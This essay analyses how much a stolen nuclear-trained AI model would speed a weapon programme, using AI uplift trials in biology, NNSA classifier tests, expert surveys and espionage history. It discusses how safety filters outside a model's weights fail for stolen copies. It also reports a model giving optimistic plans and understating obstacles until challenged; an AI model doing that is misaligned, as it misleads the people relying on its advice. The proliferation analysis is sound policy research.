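The scientists' deaths would delay a bomb only if weaponisation takes longer than getting the uranium. That was probably the case in May 2025. According to PBS's *Strike on Iran*, the IAEA reported that month that Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium was growing, but that it had found no evidence of a systematic weapon programme. A month later, American bombs probably buried much of that uranium. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported early assessments that the strikes had delayed the programme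 by only months, but that was before the 2026 war. If recovering the uranium now takes longer than training new weapon engineers, the killings may not delay a bomb.

### Could a model replace the dead scientists?

Even a model trained on another country's weapon records could not fully replace the dead scientists, because some of their work depended on personal authority and on knowing whom to trust. Six of the 11 had been senior managers at SPND, and two had links to its purchasing abroad. Tehranchi became president of a large university system and seems to have used it to help SPND obtain equipment and recruit staff.

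The scientists also knew their own programme, which a foreign archive wouldn't cover. In the Amad papers, "operating system" was a code name for the bomb. A new engineer who read an old memo about the operating system might think it was about software, and a model trained on American records could easily make the same mistake. An open-weight model with access to Iran's own papers would be much more likely to work out the meaning from the other documents. If Iran still has a digital copy of its archive, its junior engineers can already get this kind of help without stealing anything.

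A foreign model would be more like a foreign consultant. It might recognise a problem that Iran's engineers had never encountered, because another laboratory had recorded it. Iran clearly valued such advice, since it brought in more than a dozen foreign experts even though it already had foreign designs. Padovan adds that Iranian scientists with links to SPND visited Russian military research institutions at least twice in 2024. But a visiting expert can watch an experiment and ask about something the hosts hadn't thought to mention, while a model would have to rely on the hosts' description.

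The stolen model would have some advantages over a human adviser in Iran's situation. Israeli threats wouldn't stop it from working, and a strike on one computer wouldn't destroy the other copies. It might also let a smaller group do the desk work, leaving fewer people who could inform on the project. An open-weight model would have the same advantages. The stolen model would add only the foreign laboratory's experience, which Iran would be trying to apply to a different design with different equipment.

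The killings also make a stolen model harder to use safely. The senior scientists were the people best able to spot a false answer, so without them Iran needs outside advice more and is less able to judge it. Younger engineers could treat the model's answers as suggestions and check them against their own records, but they would have to test anything the records didn't cover by experiment.

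## Trials of AI help with laboratory work and nuclear questions

Moscow had to send its questions to Fuchs through couriers, and Iran brought in foreign experts. A chat model answers immediately and as often as its user likes, but it can replace an experienced adviser only if its users do better work with it. Nobody has published a test of this in weapons work. The best measurements come from biology, where researchers have given AI models to beginners in a real laboratory.

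### A randomised trial with beginners

The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

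Both groups worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The team had expected the models to double the completion rate, and so had the specialists and forecasters it surveyed:

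| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Team's assumption before the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people finished in one group and four in the other, so the result shows no sign of a large benefit but can't exclude a moderate one. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few finishers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

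The models seem to have helped most with cell culture, keeping cells healthy in a dish. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Help with one task may barely affect the final result if the other tasks remain hard. If the models had improved only cell culture, and success in one task did not depend on success in another, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77.

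When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But the AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that the models helped people get started and get further.

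The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often named the wrong DNA fragments and supplies in a task that required specific ones. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. A nuclear-trained model would probably have the same weakness with exact details.

Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Cell culture, which people usually learn from a mentor, was easier than the team expected, even without AI. So beginners can pick up some supposedly tacit skills from videos and repeated practice. This slightly favours stolen documents, since an archive may include films and photographs of people at work, and a model trained only on text would have learned nothing from them.

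### A written test that models win

Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, seem to point the other way. The test's questions, most of which include an image, cover practical problems in virology experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the Cambridge trial, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of expert virologists. The experts averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties.

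The test measures how well someone diagnoses a difficult problem from a written description and a picture. This is part of an adviser's job, and o3 was better at it than most specialists. The experts scored only 22%, but they work successfully in laboratories, where they can look at the sample again, run another experiment or ask a colleague.

A beginner has to notice a problem and describe it, whereas the writer of a test question has already decided which details matter. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants often knew too little to ask the right follow-up question or recognise a bad answer. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, and participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

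In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. Yet the models often did better alone than with the novices, which is more evidence that users fail to get the full benefit of a model's ability. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

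Results also vary between written tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reported that all the models it tested beat the average person on virology questions from SecureBio. On another test, where the models had to explain in their own words how to correct a faulty laboratory procedure, all of them scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. The claim that AI troubleshoots better than experts was therefore true of only some kinds of troubleshooting in 2025.

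The results of the Cambridge trial and the virology test are compatible, because a model can be better than a specialist at explaining why an experiment failed and still be of limited use to a person who can't do the experiment.

### Models of 2026

The trial is already dated, because OpenAI's GPT-5 came out two weeks before it ended and several generations of stronger models have followed. In a post for METR, an AI testing organisation, a member of the team calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and says it led some experts to lower their estimates of the risk (METR, 2026). The team member also warns that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, so the trial could understate how much AI can help more practised users.

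There seem to be no published randomised trials in physical laboratories that tested 2026 models, and none that tested any model with experienced scientists. Such trials are slow to arrange. The one in Cambridge cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

AI models continue to improve on written tests. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to its system card, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks. AI agents can also do some of the work without a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that agents matched or exceeded experts on tasks combining biology and software, and one model wrote and ran a procedure that worked on a laboratory robot. If that becomes routine, trials of beginners doing laboratory work will be a weaker guide to what AI can help people achieve.

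Anthropic also ran a planning exercise that bears more directly on whether a model can replace an adviser. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Their teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a plant disease specialist, and the best team without one beat one of the teams with one on every measure.

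This is good evidence that a 2026 model can give a trained scientist much of the knowledge of a neighbouring field, at least on paper. But only five teams took part, nobody carried out the plans, and no comparison group worked without AI. The specialists also spotted a technical trade-off that the model had missed.

In other tests, expert reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 produced optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until challenged. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses or were wrong by a factor of ten. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to question the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. None of the experts rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. Of three chemists, one gave it zero for usefulness and two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert.

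Absorptive capacity would matter in the same way for a weapon programme. Libya's programme would have needed a model's help more than a programme with competent engineers would, but it would also have accepted more of the model's mistakes.

### What the nuclear tests measured

NNSA has tested commercial models on nuclear questions. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began examining Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting in April 2024 and later tested a newer version. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published how much the models knew or whether they could have helped anyone build a weapon. Secrecy rules would make detailed results hard to release, because a list of the model's correct answers would confirm classified facts.

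Anthropic published results for the classifier it built with NNSA's help to flag worrying nuclear conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its launch on 21 August 2025. According to Anthropic, the classifier labelled about 96% of conversations correctly in early tests, catching 94.8% of the worrying ones and raising no false alarms.

The 96% measures how well a classifier recognises a worrying conversation, not how useful the model's answer would have been. A classifier could be perfect whether the model's answers were worthless or very dangerous.

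The test was also small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports just over 300 invented conversations, and the published rates imply that only about 80 of them were harmless. A classifier that raised no false alarms on 80 harmless conversations could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of them in the long run. In real use the classifier did raise false alarms, including on conversations about news from the Middle East, though a second system that looked at flagged conversations together recognised them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Like any filter outside the weights, it would not apply to a stolen copy.

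Anthropic's more recent documents still don't show how much nuclear knowledge its models have. The summary of risk findings in the Mythos 5.1 system card covers chemical and biological weapons and the model's ability to act on its own, but not nuclear weapons. The tests may also have stopped. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses of the technology.

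### A model that never saw the secrets

Even full results would not cover a model trained on Restricted Data, because NNSA tested commercial versions of Claude, which had learned from public and licensed text. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), co-written by the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that training on sensitive nuclear data would embed that data in a model and could give it nuclear capabilities. If so, reassuring results for commercial Claude models show very little about a model trained on such data.

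The objection is right about knowledge. A model can't reveal a secret test result it never received, and questioning it can't show what it might have done with one. The Cambridge trial has the same limitation, since its models were trained on published biology.

The NNSA results would still help estimate proliferation value, because they would help show what a programme could do without the theft. Open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so NNSA's findings on a 2024 version of Claude would probably understate the abilities of models a programme can download in 2026.

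*Fission for Algorithms* also argues that language models are too inaccurate to write safety documents for nuclear power plants, and that people tend to trust their output too much. Some of its evidence comes from older models, such as a test in which GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half the factual questions correctly. But if models are that unreliable, a thief would get unreliable answers too. A nuclear-trained model could reveal real secrets and still give bad engineering advice, so a serious security breach might save a foreign programme little time.

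### From a biology bench to a weapon programme

The participants in Cambridge could retry failed attempts, and for some tasks they got test results within a day. A weapon programme may have material for only one or two devices, and a failed part or experiment may set it back by months. Advice that prevents a failure is therefore more valuable to a weapon programme, though there are fewer failures to prevent.

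A simple formula includes both effects. Suppose a piece of work would fail $n$ times without a model. The model prevents a share $q$ of those failures but causes $m$ new ones through bad advice, and each failure costs time $c$. The time saved is

$$V = (nq - m) \times c.$$

In a hypothetical biology project, the work fails 20 times, and each failure delays it by two days. A model that prevents a fifth of these failures but causes one new one saves six days. In a hypothetical weapons project, the work fails three times, and each failure delays it by six months. If the model prevents a fifth of these failures and causes new ones in the same proportion as in the biology project, an average of 0.15, it saves an average of 2.7 months.

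Bad advice also does more harm in weapons work, where failures are more serious. If the model in the weapons project causes 0.7 new failures on average instead of 0.15, the programme loses more than two weeks. A biologist can test a suggestion by trying it, but a weapons engineer often has to check it first by calculation or against records, which takes time and the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

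A good adviser would ideally find a mistake before an expensive attempt, which requires doubting a plan that looks reasonable. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that the model tended to reassure people until they challenged it. An experienced weapons scientist might have raised doubts without being asked. Training on failure reports could make a model more cautious, but no public experiment has tested this.

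Some nuclear work is more like the biology trial. Engineers can repeat calculations, practise ordinary machining and test electronics many times without using up fissile material. Iran's centrifuge engineers had a series of broken machines to learn from. A model could give much the same kind of help with such work as the trial measured, and the small advantages at intermediate steps might add up to more over several years than they did in eight weeks. Open-weight models can also already draw on plenty of public engineering knowledge for these tasks.

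The trial left out the hardest parts of starting a secret programme. Its organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether beginners could set up a laboratory themselves. In biology the missing part might be a room of equipment that thousands of universities have, but for a nuclear weapon it includes enrichment plants or reactors. A chat model can help people plan these facilities, but it can't hide them, and inspectors or satellites may see them.

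The participants were also much less skilled than the staff of a state programme. Engineers would ask better questions and catch more errors, which should make a model more useful to them, but they would also need its basic advice less. The planning exercise suggests that trained people can benefit considerably, but nobody has measured this benefit in laboratory work.

Even if these results applied fully to weapons work, they would not show how a stolen nuclear-trained model compares with stolen documents. Both groups in Cambridge could search the published literature, and one group also had general-purpose models. That is like comparing stolen documents alone with stolen documents plus an open-weight model. To learn what a nuclear-trained model adds, researchers would need to compare a group using a general model that can search an archive with a group using a model trained on the same archive.

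Specialised training may well help. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer biology system, and say its specialised training significantly reduces the kind of errors that held their participants back. But they did not test it, and a biology system's advantage could also come from its software tools. Researchers could run the missing comparison safely using the records of an old car or aircraft factory and engineers who had never worked there.

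## What four kinds of thief would gain

There are no trials of AI help in weapons work, so proliferation experts argue from modelling, interviews and history. They disagree mainly about whether a shortage of expertise still holds weapon programmes back. Most write about AI in general, but the dispute also matters for a stolen nuclear-trained model, because a model can save time only on work slowed by a lack of knowledge.

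### The argument that AI could hide a programme

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models may soon do work that now requires scarce weapons specialists. In their worst case, the best models rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Combined with tools such as 3D printing, these models could let a state run a weapon programme with fewer experts and smaller workshops, making it harder for inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect.

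They describe the contest with an index. It takes the capability of a secret programme to evade detection, $P$, and subtracts the capability of the rest of the world to detect it, $D$. For 2025 they set

$$P - D = 20 - 50 = -30.$$

A negative index means the detectors have the advantage. The 20 and the 50 are unitless assumptions that Allison and Herzog chose to match the common view that detection is well ahead.

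In the years that follow, $P$ grows fast and then levels off at 120, because even perfect design advice leaves a programme short of material. $D$ rises in occasional steps, since governments tend to improve inspections after a crisis. As the index rises, the chance of detecting a programme falls, though never below 10%. The model also assumes that some state starts a secret weapon programme about once every 20 years. For three speeds of AI progress, it gives the chance that at least one such programme escapes detection within ten years:

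| Scenario | Early doubling time of $P$ | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, and weak detection tempts more states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% |

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the argument, not as a forecast. They also call it robust to changes in the starting gap, which may be true of the order of the three scenarios but isn't true of the percentages. In the slowest scenario, evasion overtakes detection after a little more than six years. Nobody can say whether $P$ should start at 20, as it does in the model, or at 10, but with 10 the same formulas would keep detection ahead for the whole decade, and the 16% would fall to under 1%.

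The growth rates are also open to question. Allison and Herzog based the seven-month figure on the pace of AI progress in 2025, and AI models have improved at least that fast since. But doubling a model's capability doesn't make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide.

If Allison and Herzog are right about expertise, a stolen nuclear-trained model is worth less, because their argument is about commercial, general-purpose AI that any state can get. As those models get better at weapons work, a programme can do more without stealing anything, and a stolen model can save it less time.

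### The sceptics

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects AI and other new technologies to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A state has to obtain a technology, learn to use it, fit it into an existing programme and keep its advantage once other states react, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's theft of centrifuge plans from Urenco. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions, and were for a design Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan gave up a simpler centrifuge of its own to build Khan's. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, while countries that developed simple machines by themselves took two years on average.

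Those figures give the stolen plans a proliferation value of $2 - 6 = -4$ years. That probably overstates the loss, because the two-year average comes from other countries and Pakistan might have needed longer. Even so, the stolen documents may have slowed Pakistan's programme. Khan might have learned that the design was a dead end from a model trained on all of Urenco's records, or from the rest of the documents if he had taken them.

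Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs from centrifuges because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. This is a fair point about learning to use a chat model, but a programme would still have to build and run the machinery. Montgomery discusses AI mainly as a tool for detecting weapon programmes, so he largely doesn't answer the claim that it could replace experts.

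Surveys of specialists mostly support the sceptics. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) in which 20 to 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps capable programmes more than weak ones. Many of the experts interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

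The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held workshops with VCDNP in 2025. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting nuclear material, not dangerous knowledge. But the workshops covered only theft and sabotage at civilian sites. They left out weapon design because it would have required classified information, so they can't show what a model trained on that information would add. AI companies also have an interest in the conclusion that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

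Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) give a more mixed picture in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, based on interviews with 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington. They too call fissile material the largest technical barrier. But several interviewees feared that AI and advanced manufacturing could lower that barrier by making secret uranium enrichment easier. AI might, for example, make rare know-how more accessible or help researchers recognise dead ends. This is the best reply to the sceptics, because it starts from the premise that material is the bottleneck and explains how knowledge could ease it.

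All these studies collect opinions, most of them from 2025, and none measures how fast anyone works. Both sides do agree that fissile material sets a limit, and we can work out the consequences of that limit with simple arithmetic.

### When better knowledge brings a weapon sooner

Adding a final stage to the earlier formula for the length of a programme gives

$$T = \max(M, W) + F,$$

where $M$ is the time to get fissile material, $W$ the time for weaponisation, and $F$ the time for final assembly and testing once both are ready.

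The figures here are illustrative. With $M = 8$ years, $W = 5$ and $F = 1$, the programme takes nine years. If stolen records cut $W$ to three years, it still takes nine. For a state that already has the material ($M = 0$), cutting $W$ from two years to one and a half shortens the programme from three years to two and a half.

Knowledge can also shorten $M$. In the nine-year programme, records that halved $M$ to four years would save only three years, because weaponisation would then be the slower part. Cutting $W$ to three years as well would save a fourth year, although that cut alone would save nothing. Records about making material and records about weapons can therefore save more time together than the sum of what each would save alone, which is a reason to worry about one model trained on both.

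The formula leaves out the risk of failure. Suppose a first device has a 40% chance of failing and a second attempt would take two more years. The expected delay is then 0.8 years, and advice that halved the risk would save nearly five months on average. A state with little material would save more time, since it might have to produce more material before trying again.

It also leaves out the risk of discovery, which is Allison and Herzog's concern. If other countries have a 10% chance each year of finding a secret programme, the programme has a 39% chance of lasting nine years undetected. If better planning reduces the visible activity and the yearly chance of discovery falls to 8%, that figure rises to 47%, so the programme is more likely to finish, though no sooner.

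### A terrorist group

A terrorist group can't build a reactor or an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal or buy its nuclear material. VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) considers it possible that such a group could make a crude device from public information, so it treats access to material as the main bottleneck. None of the four holdings would bring a group closer to a weapon if it had no material, and a group that did have material could find a substitute for part of their contents in public information.

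A small group would probably gain the least from documents alone. Specialists wrote them for other specialists, and many concern modern warheads that the group couldn't build. An open-weight model could explain them in plain language. The stolen model could do the same without the documents, and a few people could use it more easily than an archive of millions of pages. But the group would probably have nobody who could recognise a false answer, and enough material for one attempt at most.

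AI might help a group more with getting the nuclear material. The experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops worried that models could combine scattered public information about nuclear sites and their staff. General-purpose models can already do this, and training on warhead records would not make them better at it.

Speed could matter a great deal to a group that had already stolen material, because governments would be searching for it. Saving a few weeks on the device might decide whether the police got there in time. A stolen model is therefore most dangerous in the hands of such a group. Getting both would take two very difficult thefts, and guarding the material well is enough to keep a group from having both.

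### A state starting from nothing

A state without a nuclear industry resembles the nine-year programme. The Nth Country Experiment estimated that the plutonium plants would cost hundreds of times as much as the design work. If the stolen records cover only weapons, none of the four holdings is likely to help the state build its first bomb sooner. They could still save money and spare the engineers some failures, but only if the state has engineers who can use them, and Libya mostly did not.

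Records about producing fissile material would be more useful. If they cut $M$ from eight years to seven, the state would get its weapon a year sooner. Whether the help came from a model or documents probably wouldn't matter much, since the state would spend most of the remaining seven years building plants, training staff and running the machines. Kemp's two-year average for simple centrifuges suggests that a competent team has less to gain from stolen designs than an eight-year wait implies.

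A less competent team might repeat Pakistan's experience. Montgomery notes that borrowed technology often depends on conditions in the country it came from, such as easy access to precision engineering. American production records are written for American suppliers and machine shops. A stolen model could suggest changes to suit local industry, which drawings can't do, but the changes would be untested. An open-weight model given the stolen documents could make similar suggestions, and the engineers could at least compare them with the originals.

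A shorter $W$ has one advantage for such a state even when it doesn't change the date. With $M = 8$ and $W = 5$, weapon engineers must start work by the end of the third year. With $W = 3$ they can wait until the end of the fifth, which leaves two fewer years for a defector or a spy to reveal that the programme has a military purpose. But Allison and Herzog point out that outsiders usually detect the production of material, not weaponisation, which can take place in small laboratories. A shorter $W$ would leave the material plants just as visible.

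### A state with material but no weapon

The choice between the four holdings matters most for a state that doesn't have to wait for fissile material. According to Allison and Herzog, roughly ten technologically advanced states understand the complete fuel cycle, from uranium to fissile material, and have not built a weapon. Some of them have usable material or could make it quickly. Iran might rejoin this second group if it recovers its enriched uranium.

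An invented example shows how they might compare. In it, $M = 0$, $F = 1$, and a state that steals nothing uses public literature and an open-weight model.

| What the state has | Weaponisation (years) | Whole programme (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing stolen | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Documents alone | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Documents and an open-weight model | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Stolen model alone | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Stolen model and documents | 1.4 | 2.4 |

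The stolen model alone helps a state less than the documents combined with an open-weight model, because engineers need exact figures, which model weights store poorly. If the state already has the documents, adding the stolen model saves it a little over a month, though this figure is a guess and could plausibly be higher or lower. Heavy training on experts' grades could make the advantage several times larger, while a convincing false answer could delay the state by more time than the model had saved.

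How much the state gains also depends on its staff. Engineers in a rich industrial country could work out much of what the records contain, so the theft would save them less time. Iran has lost many of its senior weapon scientists, so it needs advice more but is less able to judge it. A state between these two, with competent engineers who have never built a weapon, would probably gain the most. Bajema and Zarka's experts similarly thought AI could help developing states refine nuclear designs if those states obtained proprietary data, which a stolen archive or a nuclear-trained model would supply.

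Saving half a year also matters more here than in a nine-year programme, because other governments have so little time to react. If they noticed the work after a year and needed 18 months to organise a response, they could stop a three-year programme with six months to spare, but would have no margin with a programme of two and a half years.

### A state that already has weapons

A nuclear-armed state already has its own material, factories and designers, so it would steal records to improve its warheads or become more confident in them. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states because these states have already refined their designs. That may be true of AI in general, but another country's secrets can contain results that even a good design team doesn't have.

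The best-known official judgment on such a theft is the US intelligence community's damage assessment of Chinese nuclear espionage, whose main findings the government published in April 1999. The analysts concluded that stolen American information had probably sped up China's work on future weapons by helping Chinese designers focus on promising approaches and avoid poor ones. China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, including the W88, which arms submarine-launched missiles, but the analysts couldn't tell whether it had also obtained blueprints.

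They thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designers than to copy American weapons. They had seen no new Chinese weapon in service that resulted from the espionage. They also couldn't separate its contribution from that of open publications, contacts between scientists and China's own research. A month later, a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox went further and said the stolen secrets gave China design information on a par with America's.

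The intelligence assessment is the more careful of the two because it distinguishes having information from being able to build the weapon. But its published findings don't estimate how much time China saved, so they don't provide a figure for proliferation value. The absence of new weapons in 1999 is also weak evidence, since a modern warhead can take a decade or more to reach service.

A language model could give this kind of help fairly well, because it could convey which approaches a laboratory had dropped even if it had not memorised the reports. This is probably the strongest historical evidence that a stolen model would help an advanced programme. An open-weight model could find the same lessons in stolen documents, although the thief might have to know what to ask for.

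Test records have a different kind of value because physicists can use them to check computer codes. The United States has relied on such codes since it stopped explosive testing in 1992, and its physicists check them against the results of about 1,000 past tests. China stopped in 1996 after 45 tests, and North Korea had carried out six by 2017. A state with few tests has little data to check its codes against, and other countries would easily detect a new explosion, which would also have serious political consequences.

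Another country's archive could partly fill that gap. If a state's codes correctly reproduced a large number of American results, its designers would have more reason to trust them. This would still be weaker evidence than a test, because the codes might be right about American devices but wrong about a different design, and old records can't show whether a factory has made a new part properly. A good archive might reduce the number of tests that a new thermonuclear weapon needs, but probably not to zero.

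For an armed state, therefore, most of the possible saving is in $F$. Suppose a new warhead takes three years to design and then six tests, at one a year, so the programme lasts nine years. If archived results make two of the tests unnecessary, it lasts seven. A better explanation of the design would save much less time. But skipping tests depends on having long series of exact measurements, so the documents and data files would be worth considerably more than the weights. The stolen model would be useful mainly as a guide to them.

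Such a thief may want other digital products more than a language model. One expert interviewed by Shaw and colleagues imagined a fully digital American weapons complex. Shaw and colleagues favour a digital transformation but warn that a "digital twin", a detailed virtual copy of the nuclear stockpile, could be a target for attack and would need the greatest possible protection. Such a copy would contain the numerical detail that a language model lacks.

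A nuclear-armed state might also want the model for reasons unrelated to building weapons. Records of faults and ageing parts could show a rival how reliable American warheads are. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but proliferation value doesn't measure it.

Nuclear-armed states with large intelligence services are probably the most able to steal a model from a classified network, but they don't need it to build a first bomb. They could, however, pass it on. The 1999 assessment could not determine whether China had shared American secrets with other countries, but it warned that China might be less concerned about sharing its older technology once it had something newer. A copy of a model could reach a state that has fissile material but no weapon, as China's 1966 warhead design reached Pakistan, and that state would have much more use for it than the original thief.
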